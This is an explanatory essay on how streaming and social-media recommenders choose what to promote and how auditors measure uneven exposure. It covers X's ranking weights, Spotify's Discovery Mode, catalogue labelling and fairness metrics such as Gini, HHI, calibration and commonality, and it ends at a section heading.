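*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) explains why Netflix's researchers measure engagement. It models how two million users in the United States chose among about 7,000 films and series, and concentrates on overall engagement and the diversity of what people watch. Both correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and retention (whether subscribers stay), so the researchers consider them strong proxies for the value of personalisation "to the firm". They add that higher retention should also reflect greater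 benefit to customers, but decline to make precise claims about how much users gain. Five of the six authors worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

The definitions also contain smaller judgements. The team counts a title as watched once someone has viewed it for a set number of minutes, similar to the 30-second rule for songs. If someone watches several titles in a day, the model keeps one at random. It doesn't treat the "continue watching" row as a recommendation, although Netflix decides where to put that row. These simplifications are reasonable for a model of viewers' choices. The model is a research tool, and nobody could use it to reconstruct the formula that ranks titles on the live service.

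The studies the Netflix team cites for the link with retention include a 2020 analysis of Spotify listeners by Ashton Anderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at Spotify. They found that people who listened to a wider range of music were more likely to remain on the service and to start paying for it. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people who care a lot about music both listen widely and keep their subscriptions. In that case, pushing everyone towards variety would not make them stay.

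*Impatient Bandits* (2023), by McDonald, Maystre and colleagues at Spotify, describes a method for identifying podcasts that users return to repeatedly over two months. Waiting two months to judge each recommendation would be too slow, so the method estimates the eventual outcome from the first few days of behaviour and revises the estimate as more data arrives. The two-month horizon is a value judgement. By this standard, a show that someone plays every week does better than one they finish in a weekend, even if they enjoyed the weekend show more. The paper explains what counted as a good recommendation in that project, but not how Spotify weighs plays, saves and skips when it ranks songs today.

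### X's published ranking code

X has disclosed much more. In March 2023 it became the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in detail, and it issued a major update in September 2025. In January 2026 it published a rewritten version. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, this version showed that a block counts against a post and a reply counts for it, but not by how much. X added the weights in August 2026. Social Media Today lists rounded versions of them, based on an analysis by the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson. X multiplies each weight by the predicted chance of the reaction and adds up the results.

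| Predicted reaction | Weight | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 | 40 |
| Reply, quote or sharing by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blocking the author | −31 | −62 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 | −86 |
| Muting the author | −59 | −118 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −468 |

The weight on a report is 468 times the size of the weight on a like, but this doesn't show that X considers a report 468 times as bad as a like is good. Each weight multiplies a probability, and the probabilities differ enormously. Suppose a post has a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.4% chance of a "not interested". The first two add 0.05 and 0.10 to its score and the third subtracts 0.17, so the total is slightly negative. A large weight may mean that X takes a reaction seriously,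 or only that the reaction is so rare that a smaller weight would have little effect. Severity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since blocking someone is more drastic than muting them but has a smaller penalty.

The weights also change. In 2023 a reply was worth 13.5 points and a like 0.5, so one reply equalled 27 likes. By August 2026, as Li and Gao note, X had cut the reply weight to 5, or ten likes. Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for "not interested" rose from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in early December. The weight of a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so comparing a single weight across versions can give the wrong answer even about the direction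 of a change.

According to Mick, X's ranking gives no weight to bookmarks, though a designer could well value saving a post to read later more than liking it. X has also built labels for posts written to attract replies, shares or clicks, and a rule that gives a labelled post no credit for the reaction it was written to attract. X evidently concluded that some replies are a sign of successful baiting. One switch needed to activate the rule is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is running.

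### What the releases leave out

Outsiders have examined the 2025 release more systematically than any other. It has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from top to bottom. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) began with the code that assembles the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the components and data behind it. They excluded code that the released timeline never calls. For the rest, they recorded whether an outsider could see both the logic and its settings, only the logic, only the request to an outside service, or only a name.

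They found 13 places where working code depends on something X had not released. The missing items included the 30 ranking weights, the models that predict reactions, and the instructions for Grok, the language model that labels posts as "spam", "low quality" or "slop". The public code sets all 30 weights to zero, so every post would get the same score if X ran it that way. The code shows how filters use some of Grok's labels but doesn't define any of them, although deciding what counts as low quality is clearly a value judgement.

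X's treatment of paying users shows how a judgement can become harder to see. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone can buy, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 timeline no longer applied these boosts but still passed the author's checkmark to the ranking model, which might use it to raise a post's score, lower it or do neither. Readers could see the preference in the 2023 code, but to find any equivalent in 2025 they would have to run the model, which X had not released, on matching posts with and without the checkmark.

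The August 2026 release closed part of this gap. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, telling TechCrunch that outsiders could now run some of the systems, including the ranker. According to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, X still withheld the live model's trained parameters, the labelling prompts and the advertising auction, among other things. These omissions matter more than they would have in 2023, because X now leaves far more to the model. In its documentation for *x algorithm*, the rewritten code, xAI says that X removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. The model learns instead from what each user liked, answered and shared. For this reason, Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the January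 version less transparent than it might seem. The code does not show whether the model has learned from past behaviour to favour some kinds of author.

### What gets into the catalogue, and under what name

A song's labels affect who hears it, especially when it has no listening history yet. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who Gets Heard?* that these labels are much more specific for Western music than for other music. Electronic dance music has genres as narrow as "melodic house", while whole traditions from Africa and Asia share the tag "world" or "ethnic". The datasets rarely record where a piece comes from, what instruments it uses or on what occasions people perform it, and most rely heavily on English tags. The paper is mainly about AI that generates music and draws on interviews and earlier studies of datasets, so it can't show how common the problem is on any streaming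 service.

A broad tag like "world" would affect what a recommender suggests. Gnawa is ritual music from Morocco, and taiko is Japanese drumming. If both are tagged only as "world", a system that relies on tags will treat them as similar and may recommend a new taiko recording to someone who plays a lot of Gnawa. If that person skips it, the log will contain evidence that even a listener who likes "world" music doesn't want taiko. Analysing the audio could separate the two if the model had learned from enough of both.

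Names written in other scripts cause a different problem. In Latin letters, the name of the Egyptian singer Umm Kulthum also appears as Oum Kalthoum and Om Kalsoum. If three distributors each use a different spelling and the service doesn't match them, a singer with 900 listeners could become three artists with 300 each. When a new recording appears under one of those names, a recommender that suggests it to fans of the artist's earlier songs will miss two-thirds of them. A singer called Anna Smith is less likely to lose her audience this way, although she may get mixed up with other Anna Smiths. When a service decides how much effort to put into matching names, it is also deciding whose catalogue is worth repairing, even if the people responsible regard the work as routine data cleaning.

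AI-generated music has forced services to state openly some of their rules on what they host or recommend. Deezer excludes fully AI-generated tracks from its recommendations. Spotify instead announced in September 2025 a filter to identify spam uploads and stop recommending them, stricter rules against voice clones that artists had not authorised, and song credits in which artists can disclose how they used AI. It said it would not rank tracks lower because of such disclosures. In January 2026, Bandcamp, an online shop where musicians sell directly to fans, banned music made wholly or substantially with AI.

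Under these rules, an honestly labelled AI-generated song could be available on Deezer but never recommended, eligible for recommendation on Spotify and banned from Bandcamp. Deezer's rule depends on how the music was made, while Spotify's depends mostly on how the uploader behaves. Deezer protects human musicians from competition for exposure, but it also excludes people who use AI tools in good faith from recommendations. Spotify doesn't exclude those people, so human musicians there must compete with any AI-generated music that isn't spam or impersonation. Spotify's credits are also accurate only if uploaders tell the truth.

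### Discovery Mode

Under the terms of Spotify's Discovery Mode, artists and labels pay a commission for exposure by accepting a lower royalty. Gambato and Sandrini (2025) explain in *Dance to My Tune!* that the lower royalty applies only to streams from certain recommendation channels, so an artist pays nothing extra when a fan searches for the song.

An artist gains only if the programme brings enough extra streams to more than offset the commission. If the commission is 30%, a song needs about 43% more streams in those channels to earn what it earned before, because 1,000 streams at the full rate pay as much as 1,429 at 70% of it. The only artist in a genre to sign up might easily get that many. If every artist in the genre signs up, their songs compete for roughly the same listening time as before, so most of them will earn less, and anyone who withdraws risks losing exposure to the rest.

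Gambato and Sandrini, economists associated with the German research institute ZEW, analysed these incentives in a mathematical model. In the model, a single platform knows what its subscribers like and streams music from two competing labels. Subscribers can choose songs themselves, which takes effort, or let the platform choose background music. The platform pays royalties, so it prefers to play the cheaper label in the background. But if it strays too far from what subscribers like, they choose more songs themselves, and the platform has to lower its subscription fee to keep them. Without Discovery Mode, this limits how far it can bias the mix. A royalty discount makes a stronger bias profitable, even after a cut in the fee.

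In the model, Discovery Mode always makes listeners put more effort into correcting what they hear, which is a pure loss. Its effect on labels depends on whether the platform already favoured one of them. If the platform had no reason to favour either label, the royalty discount creates a new advantage, and both the platform and the promoted label gain. If it already favoured the cheaper label, that label gains nothing by offering a discount for treatment it already receives, but its rival would offer one large enough to reverse the bias. The favoured label therefore accepts the discount to keep its position and earns less per stream, leaving only the platform better off.

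Gambato and Sandrini think the second case is more worrying, because it could harm the small labels that Discovery Mode is supposed to help. They cite earlier studies as strong signs that platforms' recommendations were biased before the programme existed. Their paper contains no data on Discovery Mode and relies on strong assumptions, including that listeners don't anticipate any bias in background music. It shows that a programme in which everyone takes part voluntarily can still leave participants worse off, but it can't show how many artists are in that position.

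A court case might have produced some of the missing evidence. On 4 November 2025 Genevieve Capolongo, a Spotify subscriber in New York, filed a proposed class action, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025). The complaint alleges that Spotify sold her a service as built around her tastes while hidden commercial influence shaped its recommendations, and that she kept hearing the same major-label tracks. She called Discovery Mode "modern payola", after the practice of paying radio stations to play records. Music Business Worldwide reported that Spotify called the suit "nonsense". According to AllHipHop's *Spotify Denies Payola Allegations In New Class Action*, the company also said that Discovery Mode is transparent and widely used by independent musicians.

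These positions are partly compatible, because thousands of independent musicians could use the programme while most of the promoted streams went to major labels. Figures for promoted streams by type of label would show whether this happened. What Capolongo heard is weak evidence either way, because a recommender that learns from popularity will keep playing major-label hits even without any payment.

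The case is unlikely to settle the matter. Capolongo had accepted Spotify's terms of use, which require arbitration. On 30 April 2026 the judge, John Koeltl, granted Spotify's motion to send her claims to arbitration (*Capolongo v Spotify Memorandum Opinion and Order*). He also dismissed the class claims with prejudice, so she can't bring them again, as Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit* reported. The court did not decide whether Discovery Mode is lawful, as The IP Press points out. A trial might have made Spotify's internal records public, but arbitration is normally private.

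### How engineers think about listeners

Code and contracts seldom show why a recommender's developers prefer one objective to another. The anthropologist Nick Seaver spent years studying developers of music recommenders in the United States by interviewing them, attending their conferences and doing fieldwork inside a company. He published the results in *Computing Taste* (2022).

Many of the developers Seaver met were devoted music fans who knew that most of their users were not. They sorted listeners by how much effort they would put into finding music, from obsessives to people who barely care what is on. Someone who wants to "lean back" needs a service that keeps playing with little input, while an obsessive wants tools for exploring. A developer who pictures the typical user as leaning back will take a lack of feedback as approval. Some users may lean back because the service gives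 them little else to do, in which case the design helps create the kind of listener the developers had in mind.

Seaver also traces a change in how developers defined success. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix ran a contest for the algorithm that best predicted users' film ratings, and for a time the whole field judged recommenders by the accuracy of such predictions. Later, developers cared more about whether people kept using the service, and they talked of getting users hooked. Seaver compares recommenders to animal traps, which anthropologists have long studied as objects that reflect their makers' understanding of the prey. Even so, he describes the developers as people who sincerely wanted to help others find music. They could aim both to hook listeners and to help them because they took continued listening as a sign that they had helped.

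The developers tended to imagine music as a landscape in which similar songs lie close together, and themselves as gardeners or park rangers looking after it. This makes similarity seem like a natural feature that the software only has to map. But Yandex's model learned similarity partly from an earlier recommender's choices, which suggests that recommenders also help create the similarity they measure.

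An ethnography like this can uncover assumptions that nobody would put in a technical paper. It is limited as evidence about today's services because Seaver did most of the fieldwork in the 2010s, in one country, among people who were willing to talk. Engineers' beliefs about listeners may also have little influence on a ranking if managers choose the metric or a model learns shortcuts the engineers didn't intend.

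### Limits of documents and code

Published code can mislead even careful readers because some of it may not be in use. X's 2025 release still contained parts of the 2023 system that the new timeline never used. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to settings in this leftover code, including a rule that let posts by verified authors reach strangers more easily, and filters against links to competitors. Anyone who found these by searching the files could have published alarming but outdated claims, and Bekavac and Mayer say they would have made such mistakes themselves if they hadn't checked which code was in use.

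Names in code can also mislead. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, where a list of blocked websites called "safety blocklist" included the sites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. In X's 2025 code, they found a label for each post's political leaning, with a comment saying that X used the label only for metrics and that it did not affect recommendations. Nothing in the release contradicts the comment, but systems outside the release could also read the label, so readers can't confirm the comment from the released code.

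Outsiders also cannot check that a platform runs the code it publishes. X might publish accurate weights and change them the next day, or give some users a different version in an experiment. Documents are most convincing when they count against the organisation that wrote them, as when Netflix's researchers decline to claim a precise benefit to users, and less convincing as proof that something is absent.

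Even complete and current code would not show who benefits from it. The service in the opening example might give saves five times the weight of plays because its engineers want to help unfamiliar artists. This weighting will spread exposure more widely if listeners mostly save songs by artists who are new to them, but will concentrate it further if they mostly save hits. The formula is the same in both cases, so auditors need a record of what the service recommended to determine which effect it had.

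## How uneven exposure is measured

Once auditors have a record of what a service recommended, they have to reduce it to a few numbers. Each measure reflects a view of what artists or listeners are owed. An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A service has five artists with ten songs each and recommends ten songs to each of ten listeners, making 100 recommendations.

| Artist | Genre | Share of listening | Share of recommendations |
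|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Pop | 50% | 60% |
| Ben | Rock | 20% | 20% |
| Cleo | Folk | 15% | 10% |
| Dina | Jazz | 10% | 8% |
| Emil | Jazz | 5% | 2% |

### Shares and positions

The simplest measure is a group's share of exposure:

group share = recommendations of the group's songs / all recommendations

Jazz gets 8 + 2 = 10 of the 100 recommendations, or 10%. Anyone who calls this too little is comparing it with a baseline and assuming that the group is what matters. If the service gave Emil's two recommendations to Dina, jazz would still have 10%, but Emil would have none. Group averages can hide differences between listeners in the same way. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, gives an example with two groups of users who received recommendations of similar average quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, inequality was 0.037 between the groups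 and 0.446 among the individual users.

A plain count also gives a song in tenth place as much credit as a song in first place. Position-weighted exposure adds up weights that shrink further down the list, on the view that artists are owed a chance of being noticed:

exposure = Σ *w*(*z*), summed over the positions *z* in which the artist appears.

*Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2024) describes several weights that researchers use. The table applies them to the invented service, assuming that every listener gets exactly one jazz song.

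| Weight of position *z* | Jazz's share if its song always comes first | Jazz's share if its song always comes last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a plain count) | 10% | 10% |
| 1/*z* | 34% | 3% |
| 1/log₂(*z* + 1) | 22% | 6% |
| 0.8^(*z* − 1) | 22% | 3% |
| (10 − *z*)/9 | 20% | 0% |

With the weight in the bottom row, a song in last place counts as if the service had never recommended it. The powers of 0.8 describe a listener who has an 80% chance of going on to each next song. Some researchers have assumed 50%, which would cut jazz's share in last place to 0.1%. None of these weights is right for every service. On a smart speaker, for example, almost all the exposure goes to the first song.

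### Coverage and concentration

Catalogue coverage is the share of artists (or songs) with at least one recommendation:

coverage = artists with at least one recommendation / all artists

The invented service has a coverage of 100%. Coverage reflects the norm that everyone should get a chance, and a single recommendation is enough to satisfy that norm. Emil's two recommendations therefore count as much as Ada's 60.

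The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how far the shares are from equality. With the *n* artists in order from the smallest share *s*₁ to the largest *s*ₙ,

Gini = Σ (2*j* − *n* − 1) × *s*ⱼ / *n*, summed over the ranks *j* from 1 to *n*.

For the recommendations, this is (−4 × 0.02 − 2 × 0.08 + 0 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.60)/5 = 0.512. For listening it is 0.40, so recommendations are spread less equally across artists than plays are. A score of 0 means every artist has the same share, and any departure from this counts as inequality, even if listeners like some artists much more than others.

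The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = Σ *s*ᵢ²

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Using it here applies the same norm, that a few artists shouldn't dominate. The HHI rises from 0.325 for listening to 0.417 for recommendations. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equally popular artists that would produce the same concentration, which falls from 3.1 to 2.4. Jain's index, which is common in research on recommenders, is 1/(*n* × HHI), so it contains the same information, but higher values mean more equal exposure. It falls from 0.62 to 0.48.

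The same change can affect these measures very differently. If the service gave Emil's recommendations to Dina, coverage would fall from 100% to 80%, but the Gini would rise only from 0.512 to 0.520 and the HHI from 0.417 to 0.420. The HHI squares each share, which makes small shares tiny, so it mostly reflects changes in the largest shares.

Suppose five new artists join, and nobody plays or recommends them. The HHI stays the same. The Gini rises to 0.70 for listening and 0.756 for recommendations, which halves the gap from 0.112 to 0.056. Gini coefficients from services with different catalogues are therefore hard to compare. Deezer's plan to delete tracks that nobody has played for months would lower the Gini of its streams without changing what anyone hears.

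Coverage, the Gini and the HHI also don't depend on which artist has which share. If Ada and Emil swapped recommendations, all three would stay the same, although the service would now be promoting its least popular artist. To find out who gains and who loses, an auditor has to compare each artist's recommendations with a baseline.

### Comparing recommendations with listening

Popularity lift is the percentage by which recommendations are more popular than what people already play. If *p*ᵢ is an artist's share of listening and *q*ᵢ their share of recommendations,

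popularity lift = (Σ *q*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ²) − 1.

The average play on the invented service goes to an artist who accounts for 32.5% of listening, and the average recommendation goes to one who accounts for 36.4%. The lift is 36.4/32.5 − 1 = 12%. By this standard, a recommender should offer people music no more mainstream than what they choose themselves.

Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, calculated the lift separately for each listener by comparing the person's history with a recommendation list of the same length. They defined a track's popularity as its total number of plays. They reported the result for the median listener so that people with unusual lists would not distort it, and used both the mean and the median popularity of the tracks because a few huge hits can dominate a mean. With one algorithm, the mean fell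 by 49% and the median by only 3.7%, which suggests that it left out the biggest hits but otherwise chose tracks about as popular as those in the listeners' histories.

Calibration is stricter. It requires the whole mix of recommendations to match the listener's own profile, so that each of her tastes gets its proportionate share. Lesota and colleagues measured the mismatch with a formula called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

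KL = Σ *h*_b × ln(*h*_b / *r*_b)

Here *h*_b is the share of a user's history that falls into category *b*, and *r*_b is that category's share of her recommendations. The result is 0 when the two mixes are identical. The categories were ten popularity bands, each with about a tenth of all plays, and the top band contained only 161 tracks.

The same formula works for genres. Suppose 15% of Marta's listening is jazz, but only 10% of the music the service recommends to her is. The divergence is 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.10) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.90), or about 0.012. If 20% of her recommendations were jazz, the divergence would be about 0.008, so a shortfall raises the divergence more than an excess of the same size. If none were jazz, the divergence would be infinite.

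Calibration can uncover failures that group shares miss. Suppose jazz makes up 15% of all listening, but all of it comes from a few people who play nothing else. A service that gave everyone 15% jazz would match the overall total, but those few would get too little jazz and everyone else too much. But perfect calibration favours existing tastes over new ones, because someone who has never played jazz never gets any.

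### Exposure in proportion to relevance

Listening shares partly reflect who had exposure before, so they are a poor guide to how much people would like each artist if they heard them all. Suppose that researchers play all five artists to a random sample of people and ask who would like to hear more. Ada appeals to 40% of them, Ben and Cleo to 20% each, and Dina and Emil to 10% each. These figures estimate the artists' relevance, meaning how well their music suits listeners. Exposure is proportional to relevance if

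exposure of *i* / relevance of *i*

is the same for every artist *i*. On the invented service it is 1.5 for Ada, 1 for Ben, 0.5 for Cleo, 0.8 for Dina and 0.2 for Emil. As many people like Emil as like Dina, but he gets a quarter of her exposure.

The norm is that artists deserve exposure in proportion to how much people like their work. This rules out always playing the song a listener is most likely to like, even though that seems harmless. Suppose a listener has a 51% chance of liking one song and a 50% chance of liking another. A recommender that always picks the likelier song will never play the second. With proportional exposure, it would play each song about half the time, which would make almost no difference to the listener but a large difference to the second artist.

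Rampisela and colleagues collected nine measures that combine exposure with relevance. One averages the gaps between artists' exposure and relevance, which comes to 8 percentage points here. Another, based on envy, measures whether an artist would do better with someone else's exposure. Two more count the artists who are at least 10% better or worse off than they would be if the service ranked songs at random, which would give each artist 20% of recommendations. If differences between listeners don't matter, Ada is better off, Ben is unaffected and the other three are worse off. Random ranking is an odd standard of fairness, though, since any recommender that responds to what people like will leave some artists below it.

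### Commonality

None of these measures reflects the public-service aim of a shared culture. Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, developed commonality to measure whether a whole audience becomes familiar with the same under-heard categories. They first calculate each listener's familiarity with a category, which is the share of its songs that she can expect to see before she stops looking through her recommendations. Then they multiply the results for all *m* listeners:

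commonality of category *g* = *F*(1, *g*) × *F*(2, *g*) × … × *F*(*m*, *g*)

Suppose everyone on the invented service looks through all ten of their recommendations. There are 20 jazz songs, so if the ten jazz recommendations go to ten different listeners, each listener's familiarity is 1/20 = 0.05. If all ten go to one jazz fan, the fan's familiarity is 0.5 and everyone else's is zero. Average familiarity is 0.05 either way, but commonality is about one in ten trillion in the first case and zero in the second. Ferraro and colleagues use logarithms because the products are so small.

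Commonality conflicts with calibration. If one user listens only to jazz and nobody else listens to any, a perfectly calibrated service would recommend jazz only to that user, and its commonality would be zero.

Ferraro and colleagues want human editors to choose the categories and to be accountable to communities that know the music. In their own music tests, they chose the categories of female artists, non-binary artists and eight regions of the world. They combine categories by ranking the recommenders within each one and adding up the ranks. The total therefore depends on which other recommenders are compared, so a service can't use it to assess itself on its own. The measure also counts a song as familiar because it was on the listener's list, even if she skipped it. In a large category such as female artists, one more song hardly raises familiarity.

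Ranking recommenders by commonality gave a similar order to ranking them by two existing measures of diversity and novelty, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.85, but commonality had no consistent relationship with accuracy. When the team mixed music, films and books from the chosen categories into personalised lists, commonality rose and accuracy declined gradually, so whoever sets the proportions decides how much personal enjoyment to give up for a shared culture.

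### Choosing a baseline

Jazz gets 10% of recommendations whatever the auditor compares it with, but the size of the shortfall depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Jazz's share of it | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | 15% | 33% |
| Relevance | 20% | 50% |
| Equal shares for the four genres | 25% | 60% |
| Catalogue | 40% | 75% |

With listening as the baseline, an auditor can separate what the recommender adds from what people choose anyway. Lesota and colleagues use it for this reason, and count a recommender as adding no bias if the music it recommends is as popular as the music in the listener's history. The objection is that earlier recommendations helped produce that history. If a service gives jazz 10% of its recommendations and people play what it recommends, jazz will have 10% of listening next year, and a recommender that still gives it 10% will get a perfect score. An auditor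 could use older data, or only plays that began with a search, but people also search for artists they discovered through recommendations.

The catalogue depends less on past popularity, and it is a natural baseline for an archive or a public broadcaster that wants all of its collection to reach somebody. But on a commercial service, it favours whoever uploads the most. If Emil added 50 alternative takes of his songs, jazz would make up 70% of the catalogue and its shortfall would grow to 86%, even though the service treated him no worse. With tens of thousands of AI-generated tracks arriving every day, a count of uploads is a poor measure of what artists are owed. It also leaves out musicians who never got into the catalogue.

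Equal shares require no data about demand, and they suit an editor who values variety for its own sake. But each genre's share depends on how the service divides music into genres. If the service merged pop and rock, three genres would remain and jazz's equal share would rise from 25% to 33%. If a service filed most of the world's traditions under one tag, this standard would give all of them together the same share of exposure as "melodic house".

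Relevance is the most morally defensible baseline, because it ties what artists are owed to how people respond to their work. But it is hard to measure, since hardly anyone has data like the random sample in the example. Researchers usually count a song as relevant only if the listener has already played it, so their relevance baseline also measures past listening and has the same bias. A service could get better estimates by recommending some songs at random, but listeners would hear more music they dislike.

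Burke and colleagues argue that auditors should derive their measures from what the people affected value. They point out that researchers have rarely consulted those people when designing fairness measures. An artist might care about royalties, recognition or a place on playlists, and exposure is only one route to these. Typical research datasets contain almost nothing about artists' income, which may help explain why exposure gets so much attention.

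Listening is the most useful baseline to start with when auditing a recommender, because it isolates the recommender's own contribution to unequal exposure. A perfect score against this baseline shows only that the recommender hasn't added to the existing inequality. To say that an artist is getting the exposure they deserve, the auditor needs independent evidence of relevance.

### Scores that mislead

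Even a measure with a defensible norm can produce misleading scores. Rampisela studied more than 29 fairness measures and found that many cannot reach the ends of their stated scales. The Gini is supposed to run from 0 to 1, but if the invented service recommended Ada's ten songs to everyone, the most unequal result possible, its Gini would be only 0.8. If each list has *k* different songs from a catalogue of *n*, the highest possible Gini is 1 − *k*/*n*. The gap below 1 is trivial for a catalogue of millions but matters for a small one.

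There is a similar problem at the fair end of the scale. A service that makes 100 recommendations from a catalogue of 1,000 songs can't cover more than 10% of them or get its Gini below 0.9, however evenly it spreads them. Rampisela corrects for this by rescaling:

corrected score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The invented service's Gini of 0.512 becomes 0.512/0.8 = 0.64, so it is nearer to the worst possible result than it seemed.

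Some measures are undefined in ordinary situations. Entropy, −Σ *s*ᵢ × log *s*ᵢ, is highest when all shares are equal, but it is undefined if any artist's share is zero, because zero has no logarithm. Most recommenders leave out at least one item. In Rampisela's tests on six datasets, the original formula failed for every recommender, and summing over only the recommended items solved the problem.

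Another measure counts the artists who get at least as many recommendations as an equal split would give them, rounded down. On the invented service the threshold is 20, so only Ada and Ben pass. With 100 recommendations for 1,000 songs, an equal split is a tenth of a recommendation each, which rounds down to zero. Every song then passes, so the service looks perfectly fair whatever it recommends.

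Measures also differ in how strict they are. Rampisela tested this with 1,000 imaginary users, 10,000 items and lists of ten. At one stage, every list had one item in common, and the other 9,000 slots all held different items. Coverage was about 0.9, but Jain's index was close to 0. The HHI of the same recommendations is about 0.01, which would count as very low concentration in a market, even though the HHI and Jain's index contain the same information. One measure in the study gave every recommender the same score on any given dataset. Most of the others ranked recommenders by fairness in much the same order, but gave the same recommender different scores.

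Measures that combine exposure with relevance often disagree about which recommendations are fairer. Rampisela and colleagues tested nine of them on music, film, video and shopping data. Three mostly tracked accuracy, four mostly tracked equality of exposure, and the two based on random ranking were inconsistent. For the same film recommendations, one measure gave a score indicating extreme unfairness, another moderate fairness and a third near-perfect fairness. In an artificial test, the team first recommended the same ten items to everybody, although they were relevant to only one user, then gradually replaced them until each user had ten relevant items that nobody else got. Five of the nine measures stayed between 0 (perfectly fair) and 0.0015 throughout, so an auditor using one of them would have judged even the worst recommendations almost perfectly fair.

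Rampisela concludes that the original formulas are good enough for comparing recommenders on the same data, but that anyone judging how fair a single recommender is should use the corrected versions. Auditors should avoid the equal-split measure when there are fewer recommendations than items, and should check individuals as well as groups. Because so many measures are near-duplicates, agreement between several of them is weaker evidence than it looks. Rampisela and colleagues also advise measuring fairness and relevance separately.

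To compare a fairer recommender with a more accurate one, Rampisela proposes calculating the Pareto frontier, the best combinations of fairness and accuracy that a dataset allows, and measuring how far each recommender is from a chosen point on it. Someone still has to choose that point, which is a value judgement about how to weigh fairness against accuracy.

### Missing and inferred labels

To compare genres, genders or nationalities, auditors need a label for every artist, and listening data rarely includes one. Ferraro and colleagues took artists' genders and locations from MusicBrainz, a volunteer-maintained database. Gaps in such sources can change the results considerably. When Emil and Dina both have genre labels, jazz's shortfall against listening is 33%. If Emil's label is missing and the auditor leaves him out, jazz has 8 of 98 recommendations and 10 of 95 plays, so the shortfall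 drops to 22%. If Dina's label is missing instead, it rises to 61%.

Missing labels change the other measures too. If Emil's ten songs have no label, the jazz category shrinks from 20 songs to ten, and a listener who gets one of Dina's songs counts as twice as familiar with jazz. If Marta mostly plays unlabelled jazz, the service can stop recommending it and still appear well calibrated. Position weights don't correct this, because they apply to the same incomplete groups.

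Ferraro and colleagues deleted more and more labels to test whether missing data changed how recommenders ranked against each other. The ranking by commonality stayed largely the same, while rankings by most of the fairness and diversity measures they tested changed more. The team attributes this stability to the gaps affecting every recommender equally, which is less likely in real life. If databases mostly lack labels for obscure musicians, a recommender that favours those musicians will be rated lower than it should be.

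Software can guess missing labels, but its mistakes tend to make groups look more alike. Suppose that a program labels 10% of jazz as something else and 10% of everything else as jazz, regardless of the artist's popularity. On a large service with the same shares as the invented one, jazz would seem to have 22% of listening (0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 85) and 18% of recommendations. Its share of recommendations would then appear to fall 18% short of its share of listening, about half the true shortfall. Measured against its share of the catalogue, the shortfall would appear to be 57% instead of 75%. If the program made more mistakes with unpopular artists than with popular ones, it could either understate or overstate the shortfall.

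There may be no single correct label for gender or nationality. A program that infers gender from first names with only two options will mislabel every non-binary artist, and neither option fits a band with both men and women in it. Ferraro and colleagues assigned musicians to regions by location and films by country of production. A Senegalese singer who lives in Paris would count as West African in a study based on birthplace, but not in one based on location.

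Auditors can calculate the Gini, the HHI and coverage for individual artists without such labels, but they need to know which records belong to the same artist. If a typing error listed Ada under two spellings, each with 30% of recommendations, the HHI would fall from 0.417 to 0.237 and the Gini from 0.512 to 0.36, making the service seem much more equal than it is.

The most reliable way to fill in missing labels is to ask artists to describe themselves, though some won't answer and others may not want a streaming service to hold the information. Auditors can also report how much the missing labels could change the result. If Emil's genre is unknown, they could calculate jazz's shortfall against listening twice, counting him first as jazz and then as something else, and report that it is between 20% and 33%.

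## Tests on recorded listening data

Researchers outside the streaming companies rarely know what a service recommended to each user, so most of them run algorithms on published records of past behaviour. These tests are called "offline" because no live user sees the recommendations. They are inexpensive, and anyone with the same data can repeat them.

### How an offline test works

Suppose Marta's log contains 50 artists. The researchers hide ten of them and train an algorithm on the other 40 and on other people's logs. The algorithm then recommends ten artists outside those 40. If three of the ten are hidden artists, its precision for Marta is 30%. Many tests use a related score, NDCG, which gives more credit for hidden artists near the top of the list. In other tests, the algorithm predicts how often Marta played each hidden artist, and the researchers report the average error.

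Researchers can also compare the recommendations with Marta's profile, for instance by calculating the popularity lift. An algorithm can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. For example, it might recommend three of her hidden artists but fill the remaining seven places with hits she has never cared for.

### Listeners with niche tastes

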